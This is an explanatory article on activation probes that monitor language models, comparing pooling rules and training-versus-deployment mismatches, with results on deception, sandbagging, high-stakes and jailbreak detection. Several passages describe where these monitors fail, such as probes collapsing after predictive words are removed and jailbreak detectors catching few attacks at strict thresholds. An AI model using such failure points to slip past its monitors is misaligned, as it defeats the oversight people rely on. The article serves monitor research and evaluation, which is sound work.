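# Activation probes trained on some token positions and applied at others

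## What an activation probe reads, and how training and deployment can differ

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numerical states as input and estimates whether a text, or the model's own behaviour, has some property, such as whether a request is dangerous or an answer is deceptive. Developers like using probes as monitors because the model already computes those states to produce its reply. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes need about six orders of magnitude less computation than a second, medium-sized language model used as the monitor. A language model produces one state for every small piece of text it processes, but a monitor usually has to return one verdict on the whole text. The developer must therefore choose which states to use and how to combine them,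 both in training and in deployment, and the two choices can differ.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately, and the model adds both results to the token's existing vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines a token's activation at a given layer as the sum of its input embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. McKenzie and colleagues took activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, where each activation has 8,192 numbers. A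 200-token message gives such a probe 200 of these vectors.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a mask sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Only the last token can draw on the whole text. *Follow the Features* (2026), a paper on selecting training data by its internal features, gives this as its reason for using only the last token.

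Because of the causal mask, an activation from the middle of a reply doesn't change when the rest of the reply arrives. A probe applied to the middle of a finished text therefore reads the same vector that a monitor would have read while the model was still writing. The last token of a complete text differs from earlier ones because more text precedes it, and often because it is a full stop or a formatting marker that closes the turn.

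Formatting markers also affect averages. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for high-stakes requests and found that 53% of the tokens in a training example were chat formatting, identical in both classes. They removed this formatting because it diluted the signal. For deception, they restricted the probe to the assistant's answer because the instructions before it stated whether the assistant was honest or deceptive. Researchers therefore choose which tokens are eligible before they average or take maxima over them.

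### From one activation to a score

A linear probe computes, for the activation h of a single token,

s = w·h + b.

Here w is a vector of weights with the same length as h, b is a constant, and the dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The vector w is the probe's direction, and s is the probe's score. Logistic regression is a common way to find w and b from labelled examples. A simpler way to find w is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones.

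The sigmoid function turns a score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2.2 becomes 0.9. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability exceeds a threshold. Since the sigmoid always rises with s, a threshold of 0.9 on the probability is equivalent to a threshold of 2.2 on the score. Thresholds carry over less easily between probes because, as Bajwa and Poesio point out, logistic regression centres its scores at zero and the difference of averages does not.

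### Combining many scores into one

A text of n tokens has n scores, s₁ to sₙ, so classifying the whole text requires a pooling rule that reduces them to one number. McKenzie and colleagues define and compare six such rules. The table applies each rule to a made-up text of five tokens with scores −2, 0, 4, 1 and −1, as if the probe had responded to one phrase in the middle.

| Pooling rule | Formula | Working | Result |
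|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | the fifth score | −1.00 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| Max | largest sₜ | the third score | 4.00 |
| Rolling window of k tokens | largest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁)/k | k = 2; window means −1, 2, 2.5, 0 | 2.50 |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ αₜsₜ, where αₜ = e^(sₜ/φ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/φ) | φ = 5; weights 0.11, 0.17, 0.37, 0.21, 0.14 | 1.34 |
| Attention | Σ αₜsₜ, where αₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ e^(q·hⱼ) | weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 |

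With a threshold of 2, the maximum and the rolling window flag this text, and the other four rules do not.

Softmax weighting makes high-scoring tokens count more, and the temperature φ controls how much more. At φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, the result is between the mean and the maximum. At φ = 1 it would be 3.75, nearly the maximum, and as φ grows it approaches the mean. Attention pooling also takes a weighted average, but the weights come from a second learned vector, the query q, so a token can get a large weight without a high score. In the example, the token that scores 4 gets a weight of 0.2, while the next token, which scores only 1, gets 0.5.

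Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) extend these rules in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They first pass every activation through a small neural network to get a transformed vector yₜ. They then use several attention heads, each with its own query and scoring vector v, and add up the heads' results. Their MultiMax probe drops the attention weights and adds up each head's highest token score, Σ over heads of max v·yₜ. With one head, this is ordinary max pooling. Another design takes an attention-weighted average within each short window and keeps the highest average. With the attention weights from the table and two-token windows, this gives 2.67, from the pair of tokens that score 0 and 4.

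### When the order of averaging and scoring matters

Some authors average the activations first and score the result. Others score every token and average the scores. For a linear probe the two give the same number:

(1/n) Σ (w·hₜ + b) = w·((1/n) Σ hₜ) + b.

Averaging the activations and then applying a linear probe gives the same result as applying the probe to each token and averaging the scores, because the dot product distributes over the sum and averaging n copies of the bias b returns b. The same is true of any weighted average whose weights add up to one, including attention. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies attention weights to the activations and then a linear readout, while McKenzie and colleagues apply them to the scores, but the two are the same probe.

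The maximum has no such property, and "max pooling" can mean two different operations. In the table above, it means taking the highest token score. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), it means taking the largest value across tokens in each dimension of the activations, which yields a new vector for the probe to score. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe's direction is (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so the highest is 3. The dimension-by-dimension maximum is (3, 3), which is neither token's activation and scores 0.

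The equality also fails for non-linear probes. A probe that replaces negative scores with zero outputs 0, 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the five tokens, with a mean of 1, whereas the same operation on the mean score gives 0.4. Kramár and colleagues' formula for their mean-pooled neural-network probe runs the network on each token and then averages the outputs. Reversing those steps would produce a different classifier. Averaging probabilities also differs from averaging scores, because the sigmoid is non-linear. The five scores correspond to probabilities of 0.12, 0.50, 0.98, 0.73 and 0.27, which average 0.52. The mean score of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.60, so the two results fall on opposite sides of a 0.55 threshold.

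Despite the identity, training on averages does not constrain the individual token scores, only their average. A text with token scores of 10, −8, 10, −10 and 0 has a mean of 0.4, so a probe under mean pooling gives it the same score as the text in the table. The maximum token score is 10 in this text and 4 in the one in the table.

### Training rule and deployment rule

The training rule specifies which token positions the developer uses to fit the probe and how to combine them. The deployment rule specifies which positions produce the score in use and how to combine them. A comparison of pooling rules is matched if each probe uses the same rule in training and deployment. Such a comparison cannot show what happens when the two rules differ.

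In one variant, Sadeghi and Becker compute a direction once, from last-token activations, then take its dot product with the activation of every token in a new text and keep the largest value. This variant has the same weight vector as their ordinary last-token probe, but it can give the same text a different score. They note that this could go wrong because activations at intermediate tokens have their own class averages and spread, so a direction estimated from them would be different.

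| Mismatch | What changes between training and use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position mismatch | the token positions | A developer fits the probe on the end of complete texts, then runs it on every token of a stream |
| Pooling mismatch | the way of combining tokens | A developer fits the probe on the average of each conversation, then sets it to raise an alarm when any one token crosses the threshold |
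| Length shift | the length of the texts, under an unchanged rule | A developer fits a mean-pooled probe on messages of 20 to 200 words, then averages over transcripts of several thousand tokens |

These mismatches can occur together, as in the variant in Sadeghi and Becker, which changes both the positions and the pooling. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks probe scores through a model's reasoning. Its baselines are fitted on the final token or on the average of a text, then applied after each new token to the current token or to the running average. Using the current token creates a position mismatch. Using the running average keeps the pooling rule the same, but the average covers only a few tokens near the start of the text, which is a length shift towards short texts. These mismatches also occur in production systems, including the probes that Kramár and colleagues built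 for Google's Gemini models.

Text length affects the mean and the maximum in opposite ways. If one token scores 4 and all others score 0, the mean is 0.8 in a text of five tokens and 0.04 in a text of a hundred. The maximum stays at 4, but a longer harmless text has more chances to produce a stray high score. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that ten independent chances of a false alarm, each with a probability of 5%, produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Neighbouring tokens are hardly independent, and without that assumption the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

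*ADTGuard* (2026) observes that developers often train streaming monitors on one label per response and then want a prediction at every token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two conversations that begin identically, one of which later turns harmful. The shared opening is harmless, but it is labelled "harmful" in one copy and "harmless" in the other, so a standard training loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. To address this, the paper weights each token's loss by a softmax over the scores, so that tokens the probe already scores as harmless contribute almost nothing. This resembles softmax-weighted pooling, but it weights the training errors and does not change how the probe computes scores in deployment. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein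 and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of this loss for a probe that monitors coding agents, and its main comparison scores each labelled chunk of text by its highest-scoring token. As the temperature falls towards zero, the loss approaches one based only on that token, so the temperature determines how closely training matches evaluation. Because this kind of training rule is part of the loss function, a description of the probe's architecture would not reveal it.

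### Measuring what a mismatch costs

At a given threshold, recall is the share of positive texts the monitor catches, the false negative rate is the share it misses (one minus recall), and the false positive rate is the share of negative texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Reports therefore often give recall at a fixed false positive rate, commonly 1% or 5%. The threshold for a 5% rate is the score that 5% of a set of harmless texts exceed.

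Whether the rate holds depends on those texts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on curated instructions. Their linear probe raised false alarms on 12% to 20% of prompts from real users, depending on the language model. A recall figure "at 5%" can therefore come from a threshold fitted to the test data or from one fixed in advance, and only the second resembles deployment.

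AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores and requires no threshold. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Calibration concerns the size. Of the texts to which a well-calibrated probe assigns a probability of 0.8, about 80% are positive. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly gave probabilities that were too low relative to the labels, which came from the language model GPT-4o. When they wanted to pass uncertain cases on to a stronger monitor, they picked those nearest the median score instead of those nearest 0.5. Halving every score would pull all the probabilities towards 0.5 and ruin a good calibration without moving the AUROC at all. (Tehabsim and colleagues use "calibration" for setting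 the threshold, which is a separate matter.)

A probe can keep its AUROC but lose recall if its scores shift and its threshold doesn't. Suppose a change of pooling rule lowers every score by 2. The texts stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a harmful text that used to score 3 now scores 1 and falls below a threshold of 2.2. Lowering the threshold by 2 restores the original classifications.

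The other way is harder to undo. If a test set has 1,000 harmless texts and 100 harmful ones, and 20 of the harmless texts score above every harmful one while the other 980 score below every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.98. A false positive rate of 1% allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to fall among the scores of those 20 texts, and recall is zero. At a rate of 2%, recall would be 100%. The AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless texts, so the highest-scoring harmless texts have very little effect on it, even though a strict threshold falls among their scores.

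Real detectors come close to this. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector on Llama-2 that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples. Against a jailbreak that appends a suffix to a harmful request, it reached an AUROC of 0.942, but it caught only 11% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Their linear probe on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.950 over twelve kinds of attack, with a recall of 71% at a threshold set for 5% false positives and 36% at one set for 1%. Gao reports a larger gap for a probe on averaged activations that was meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in its tool results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold fixed for 5% false positives. That sample is small, two short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand, and part of the gap arises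 because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the 5% false positive rate applies to cases of ten attempts each.

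## Reading the last token or averaging all tokens

Reading the last token and averaging all tokens are the simplest pooling rules. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of pooling rules, notes that published work usually uses one of these two without testing alternatives. With either rule, the probe learns only its direction and constant. Reading the last token relies on the language model having gathered the relevant information at the end of the text, while averaging relies on that information being detectable at many tokens.

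### The case for the last token

Only the last token can draw on the whole text, and training also teaches the model to gather information there. A language model predicts the next token from the last token's activation in the final layer, so any information it uses for that prediction has to reach that activation. The activation is therefore a selective summary of the text. It can omit a fact that the model uses several sentences later, because later tokens can attend directly to earlier ones.

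In a finished text the last position is easy to find, and it often holds the same full stop or formatting marker in every example. Identical tokens start with identical embeddings, so if their activations differ at a later layer, the difference must come from the preceding text. For *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 multi-step arithmetic problems and made corrupted copies in which an earlier step had a wrong answer, such as one ten times too large. They trained linear probes to tell the corrupted prompts from the clean ones. At layer 0, which holds only the embeddings, last-token probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance) in all five models. One layer later, the AUROC was 0.38 to 0.41 higher.

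Mean-pooled probes already reached about 0.91 at layer 0. Goel and colleagues explain this partly by noting that the average includes tokens that come after the model has processed the error. But at layer 0, attention has not yet moved information between tokens, so the probe can only have used which tokens the prompt contains and in what proportions. The most likely cue is the wrong number or unit itself, whose embedding is part of the average. That cue may be useful to a developer who only wants to catch errors, but the last token is the better choice for someone who wants evidence that the model has detected the error.

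Reading sentences at a common end point also seems to help a probe carry over to new kinds of text. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used 40 sets of English sentences, annotated with the word where an ungrammatical sentence goes wrong, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". For each of 25 models, they fitted one probe per set at this critical word and another at the closing punctuation mark. They tested every probe on all 40 sets, at the same position where they had fitted it. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes fitted on shuffled labels, by at least 5%.

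Probes at the final punctuation mark succeeded on more combinations of sets, while probes at the critical word were more accurate when they succeeded. Testing a probe on the same grammatical phenomenon instead of a different one raised accuracy by an average of 14.0% at the critical word, but only 6.6% at the end. The activation at the critical word seems to keep more detail about the particular violation, while the final activation seems to keep more of what violations have in common. Li and Kim's result favours the last token over one in the middle of the sentence, but they read only the last layer and didn't compare either position with an average over the whole sentence.

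The last token is a bad place to read the activation if the model kept generating text after the part of interest. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that repetition, drift and inconsistent continuations often corrupt the activation at the final token of a generated answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects more generally that most probes for truthfulness read the last token, which assumes that a signal from several tokens earlier survives until the full stop. In "Boston is in the US.", it would be more reasonable to read the activation right after "in the", where the statement is about to become true or false.

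*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) mainly reads the exact answer tokens, the words that answer the question. It cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who found that these tokens give the strongest signal for detecting hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. Finding those tokens requires either the correct answer or a second language model, and a live monitor may have neither. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* needs neither because it reads the last token of the first generated sentence, where models often state their answer.

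### The case for the mean

Averaging reduces noise. Suppose a property raises the score by Δ at k of a text's n tokens, and every token's score also has random noise with standard deviation σ, independent of the other tokens. The mean score then rises by kΔ/n and has noise of σ/√n, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

(kΔ/n) / (σ/√n) = kΔ / (σ√n).

If the last token is one of the k, its ratio is Δ/σ, so the mean is better when k is larger than √n. In a text of 100 tokens, the property has to show at more than ten tokens for the mean to be better. The mean's ratio is ten times the last token's if the property shows at all 100 tokens, and a tenth of it if the property shows only at the last token.

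Tokens in real text share context, so their noise is correlated. If the noise at any two tokens has correlation ρ, the noise in the mean is σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ), which never falls below σ√ρ. At ρ = 0.25, averaging 100 tokens only about halves the noise. The mean therefore beats the last token only if the property shows at more than half of the tokens.

Some properties, such as the language of a text, show at almost every token. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that vectors representing a language worked better when they came from averages than from last tokens, which were sensitive to punctuation. It used the vectors to steer a model's output, not to classify text. By contrast, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two texts differ only at the last token, the mean-pooled difference is the last-token difference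 divided by the length of the text.

Averaging may also suit a model's replies better than its prompts. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They then measured how well the similarities between its activations matched the similarities a vision model computed between the images. The average over 128 generated tokens matched better than any single generated token. Averaging over the prompt did no better than the best single prompt tokens, which were near the end. This is consistent with the causal mask, which lets early prompt tokens attend to only a little of the prompt, while every generated token can attend to all of it. The experiment used no labels or probe, so it is only indirect evidence about monitors.

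Mean pooling, like reading the last token, needs less data than attention pooling because the probe has nothing to learn about positions. With activations of 8,192 numbers, a linear probe has 8,193 parameters under either fixed rule, and attention pooling adds 8,192 for its query. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples, using mean, maximum, last-token and softmax-weighted pooling among others. Using many negative examples, instead of matching the number of positives, raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Those gains are averages over the five best probes, so they don't show whether mean pooling or last-token reading works better with scarce data.

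### Comparisons with the same rule in training and use

Bajwa and Poesio tested probes for both a property that is spread over the text and one that shows at its end. High-stakes conversations are an example of the first, since any turn can raise the stakes. Sycophancy, or deferring to a user's mistaken belief, was the second. Its test replies were sentences such as "I think 18 - 12 = 5", in which only the final number shows whether the assistant deferred. They fitted every probe by both logistic regression and the difference of averages, and tested it on data from a different source or domain than its training data.

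| Property | Fitting method | AUROC, last token | AUROC, mean | Recall at 1% false positives, last token | Recall at 1% false positives, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.774 | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| High stakes | Difference of averages | 0.687 | 0.737 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Sycophancy | Logistic regression | 0.847 | 0.825 | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Sycophancy | Difference of averages | 0.879 | 0.802 | 20.0% | 1.8% |
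| Deception | Logistic regression | 0.571 | 0.722 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Deception | Difference of averages | 0.696 | 0.679 | 3.3% | 1.8% |

The AUROCs for high stakes and sycophancy are as expected from the two cases. McKenzie and colleagues' last-token probe also did badly on high-stakes conversations. On these conversations, averaging gives a better AUROC than using the last token, but it doesn't improve the ranking near the top. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches no more positives, and both rules miss about 95% or more of them.

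For deception, whether it is better to read the last token or average all tokens depends on how the probe is fitted. The comparison is also uneven, because the last token is of a different kind in training and testing. Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words off each training statement, so its last token falls mid-sentence, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The test answers are complete, so their last token is usually a punctuation mark. The AUROC of the last-token logistic-regression probe fell from 0.996 on held-out statements of the training type to 0.571 on the test answers. The change of position may explain part of this drop, but not all of it, because the mean-pooled version also fell, from 1.000 to 0.722. The choice of layer slightly favours the mean throughout, since Bajwa and Poesio picked the layer where a mean-pooled probe did best.

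Reading the last token or averaging all tokens makes almost no difference on an easy task, detecting planted errors. Goel and colleagues trained a probe at every layer under both rules and kept the best combination for each model. Across the five models, last-token probes reached AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.994 and mean probes 0.980 to 0.997, and the two never differed by more than 0.005 within a model. In a second run in the same paper, the last-token probe at the same layer of Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.995 instead of 0.985, a change twice as large as any gap between the rules. Under either rule, the probes that detected the errors did no better than chance on the harder task of predicting whether an error would spoil the final answer.

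Agarwal's benchmark is much broader, with 17 concepts from academic tone to toxicity, 19 pooling rules and three models of seven to nine billion parameters. The passages have 300 to 500 tokens for all but two concepts. Mean pooling has an average AUROC of 0.770 and last-token reading 0.764. These averages partly obscure the difference, because five concepts are near or below chance under every rule and six are easy under almost any rule. Over the 51 combinations of concept and model, mean pooling has an average rank of 7.0 and last-token reading 13.1. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, last-token reading is ahead, with an average AUROC of 0.777 to mean pooling's 0.767.

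Reading one random token from the passage gives an average AUROC of 0.765, about the same as reading the last token. This is some evidence against the idea that the end of a text holds a special summary, though Agarwal cut the passages to length, so they may end mid-sentence. Averaging all tokens also helps little, raising the AUROC by only 0.005 over one random token.

The highest-scoring rule in the benchmark, at 0.780, splits each passage into four nearly equal chunks, averages each chunk and then averages the four results. If the chunks were exactly equal, this would be the same as averaging all the tokens. Under the published formula, the last chunk is at most three tokens shorter than the others, so the two rules should give nearly the same vector for a passage of several hundred tokens. Yet their reported scores differ by 0.010, while the scores for the ordinary mean and the last token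 differ by only 0.006. Unless the two concepts with short passages explain the whole 0.010 difference, either the code doesn't follow the formula or the benchmark can't resolve differences this small.

Smaller comparisons are also split. Sadeghi and Becker found that mean pooling did better for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but the difference was not significant. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) averaged only the last five or ten tokens, which sometimes did slightly better than the last token alone on one dataset and often did worse on another. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), the mean did better on a five-class dataset and the last token did better on a fourteen-class one, each time by 0.015 or less in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

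A document-search model in *M3DR* (2025) scored 49.3 with last-token reading and 35.9 with mean pooling, on a 100-point measure of the quality of its top five results. Its developers trained the model itself to produce a useful vector, so training could move the relevant information to the last token. Training a probe on a frozen model can't do this, because it doesn't change the activations.

### When the answer format changes

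An experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows that answer format can affect the two kinds of rule in opposite ways. It followed up an earlier failure of probes trained on role-playing dialogues, in which a character either lies or tells the truth. The experimenter had tested these probes on responses to multiple-choice questions, in which a model either answers honestly or sandbags (deliberately underperforms). In all five models, the probes tended to rank sandbagging responses below honest ones, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Because the dialogues were free-form and the multiple-choice responses followed a fixed structure with tags, averaging over the whole response might have made the probes react to format.

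To test this explanation, the experimenter rewrote each of 912 responses as "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the answer the response had chosen, and kept the original labels. One probe used the average activation over the whole response, and another used the average over its final four tokens. The experimenter fitted both probes by logistic regression on the same 287 role-playing examples, then applied them unchanged to the original and rewritten responses. The four-token window came from exploratory work on Llama-3.1-8B, and the experimenter fixed the whole procedure before running it on the 3B model.

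| Tokens averaged, in training and in use | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, rewritten responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter later found a mistake in how the code assembled some of the training dialogues, but correcting it only reduced the difference to 0.395. Using the final four tokens worked far better on the original responses, but using the whole response worked slightly better on the rewritten ones.

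This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because each rule had its own probe and the direction changed along with the tokens. Three of the four AUROCs are below 0.5, so the experiment mostly measures how badly the probes rank responses, and none of the four would make a usable monitor. The single template always puts the answer near the end and deletes the reasoning that got a response labeled "deceptive". Two rewritten responses with the same answer are identical, so only the preceding question and instructions can separate them.

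Knowing only which test a question came from is also enough to predict the labels with an AUROC of 0.946. The pattern held within each test, but one test had only 21 deceptive responses and another had only 29 honest ones. The confirmation used one model, from the same family as the model that suggested the window. On Gemma-2-9B, which the experimenter had also explored, the template hardly changed the whole-response AUROC.

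Given those limits, the experiment shows that the opposite movements can happen, but not how often they do. That is still reason to be careful with the comparisons above, because nearly all of them test each property in one or two formats, and the rule that works best on free-form replies may not work best when the same model has to answer in a template.

### Whether the choice of tokens matters much

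Some evidence suggests that developers should worry about other choices before which tokens a probe reads. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes for Gemma-2-9B on identical factual statements that followed two system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), one asking for honesty and one for deception. They varied the wording of these prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the response tokens averaged, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

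The wording of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. A repeat on Llama-3.3-70B gave 71.0% for the prompts and 0.3% for the tokens. Variance exaggerates the contrast because it squares differences, but even in units of AUROC the prompts produced about 11 times as much spread as the tokens. On one set of questions that pressured the model to lie, a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697, from 0.374 with the default prompt. Apart from the one on the original sandbagging responses, none of the differences above between last-token reading and mean pooling is nearly as large.

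Agarwal reaches a similar conclusion in *PoolBench*, where the method for computing the direction changes the average AUROC by up to 0.147, while the best pooling rule is only 0.016 better than the last token. But one weak method accounts for most of the 0.147. Developers are more likely to choose between logistic regression and the difference of averages, which are only 0.006 apart, the same as the gap between averaging all tokens and reading the last one.

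Natarajan and colleagues' result is good evidence that someone who trains a deception probe on averaged activations should work on the prompts before adjusting the token range. It doesn't show how much a mismatch between training and use hurts performance. The researchers always took the mean over one of five sets of tokens: the first five, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, or the formatting tokens only. They didn't test probes that read only the last token or took a maximum, or probes trained with one rule and used with another.

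How much of the variance a choice explains also depends on which options the researchers include. In Agarwal's benchmark, probes on the first token of a passage have an AUROC of 0.50, because that token precedes all the content. If half of the 2,000 probes had read such a token, the choice of tokens would have explained far more of the variance and the prompts far less. The prompts did cover a wide range. Natarajan and colleagues' pairs include seven controls about harmless behaviour such as joking, which would have increased the spread if the 2,000 probes included them.

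The 0.6% is also an average effect, so a token range that helps with some prompts and hurts with others would mostly add to the 23.6% of variance that none of the four choices explains. Because the analysis uses only AUROC, it would not show a loss of recall at a fixed threshold.

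## Taking the strongest tokens or windows

A single sentence can make a long conversation harmful. Averaging over the whole text dilutes the evidence from that sentence, and the last token reflects it only if the language model carried the information forward. Max pooling keeps only the highest token score, so the harmless text around the sentence can't lower it.

### When a few tokens carry the evidence

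Max pooling works better than averaging when a property strongly affects only one token. For example, a text might have 100 tokens whose scores have independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the property might raise one token's score by 5σ. This raises the mean by only half of the mean's own standard deviation, so averaging gives an AUROC of about 0.64. The highest score is typically about 2.5σ in a text without the property and about 5σ in a text with it, so max pooling gives an AUROC of about 0.99. But if the property instead raises every token's score by 0.5σ, the mean separates the two kinds of text almost perfectly, while the maximum reaches an AUROC of only about 0.8.

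In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) found that probes reading only the final token of a prompt missed unsafe requests, even though the same probes could detect evidence of them in earlier tokens.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) adds an argument about training. Its detector looks for false statements in a model's answers. It passes each token's activation through a small learned layer that sets negative outputs to zero, takes the largest value of each output across the tokens, and scores the resulting vector. Averaging across the tokens instead can shrink the gradient, which determines how far a training step moves the parameters, because tokens where an output is zero add nothing to that output's gradient but still count in the average. If every output is active (above zero) on a tenth of the tokens, and the token with the highest value also has the largest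 activation among the tokens where that output is active, the squared gradient is at least 100 times larger under the maximum.

A larger gradient doesn't guarantee a better detector, since a higher learning rate would have a similar effect, and the result holds whether or not the highest-scoring token is the informative one. Still, in experiments on long answers, where an error may occupy only a few words, the detector did better than probes at fixed positions and matched or beat mean pooling. All of this applies to probes trained on the maximum token score. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted a direction on last tokens and then switched to the maximum, the AUROC fell in all six of their comparisons.

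### Sentences about companies

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compares three pooling rules: last token, mean and maximum. It tests them on three tasks, one each for detecting environmental, social and governance (ESG) content in sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts labelled 2,000 sentences for each task. The researchers fitted one linear classifier per layer and combined the layers' scores with logistic regression. They used the same pooling rule in training and testing.

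| Task | Best rule and model | Accuracy | Same model under other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Last token, Qwen-3-8B | 0.951 | Max 0.950, mean 0.942 |
| Social | Max, Qwen-3-8B | 0.922 | Mean 0.911, last token 0.903 |
| Governance | Max, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.864 | Last token 0.860 |

Only the social task gives much evidence about pooling. On that task, max pooling was the best of the three rules for all four language models. On the other two tasks, the gaps between the maximum and the last token are well inside the 95% intervals, which extend 0.010 to 0.016 either side. For Llama, the order reversed on a separate split of the governance data with 500 test sentences, where the last token scored 0.876 and the maximum 0.874.

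The study suggests that the environmental task is easy enough that the last token's summary is sufficient, while taking the maximum picks up the few strong signals in harder sentences. That may be right, but the prompt also helped the last token, because the researchers placed each sentence inside a prompt that asked about the concept, and the final token came after the question. Rewording the governance prompt changed the last-token probe's accuracy by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points, more than any gap in the table.

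This study also takes the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens, rather than the highest token score. Its inputs are single sentences, so averaging is unlikely to dilute a strong signal much.

Another test used ten-sentence paragraphs in which anywhere from zero to ten sentences were about the topic. The researchers measured the rank correlation between a probe's score and the number of sentences on the topic, where 1 means the two rank the paragraphs in the same order. Max pooling had been the preferred rule for six combinations of model and task, but in five of them a mean-pooled probe had the higher correlation. On governance with Qwen-3-8B, for example, the correlation was 0.82 for the mean and 0.61 for the maximum. Max pooling is suited to detecting whether a topic appears anywhere in a text, but mean pooling is better for measuring how much of the text is about it.

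### When one odd token sets off the alarm

The sensitivity that helps max pooling find a brief signal also lets one misleading token determine the result. This matters because probes often respond to vocabulary, not only to meaning. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of linear safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed highly predictive words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues likewise found in controlled experiments that probes for malicious inputs learn superficial patterns. A probe direction that tracks keywords is a problem under any pooling rule, but a keyword has to outweigh the rest of the text under an average, while one occurrence is enough under the maximum.

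The usual remedy is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average. With 16-token windows, a single token that scores 8 among neighbours that score 0 produces an average of 0.5, while a harmful sentence of 16 tokens that each score 3 produces an average of 3. Window averaging therefore ranks the sentence above the stray token, whereas max pooling would rank the stray token higher. Averaging 16 scores also cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter.

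Averaging over a window still dilutes short evidence. If four tokens in a 16-token window score 6 each and the other twelve score 0, the average is only 1.5, so a threshold of 2 misses them. Choosing a window length therefore means guessing how long the evidence lasts.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic uses such windows. It monitors conversations with Claude for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token t, it joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one long vector and computes a linear score zₜ. During training, it then averages the 16 latest scores:

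z̄ₜ = (zₜ₋₁₅ + … + zₜ)/16.

Training skips the first 15 positions because the 16-token window isn't full yet. A text shorter than 16 tokens gets a single average over all its tokens. In deployment, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens replaces the window, because it requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. In the tests, an alarm at any point in the conversation counted as a detection, so the verdict on a whole conversation depends on its highest smoothed score.

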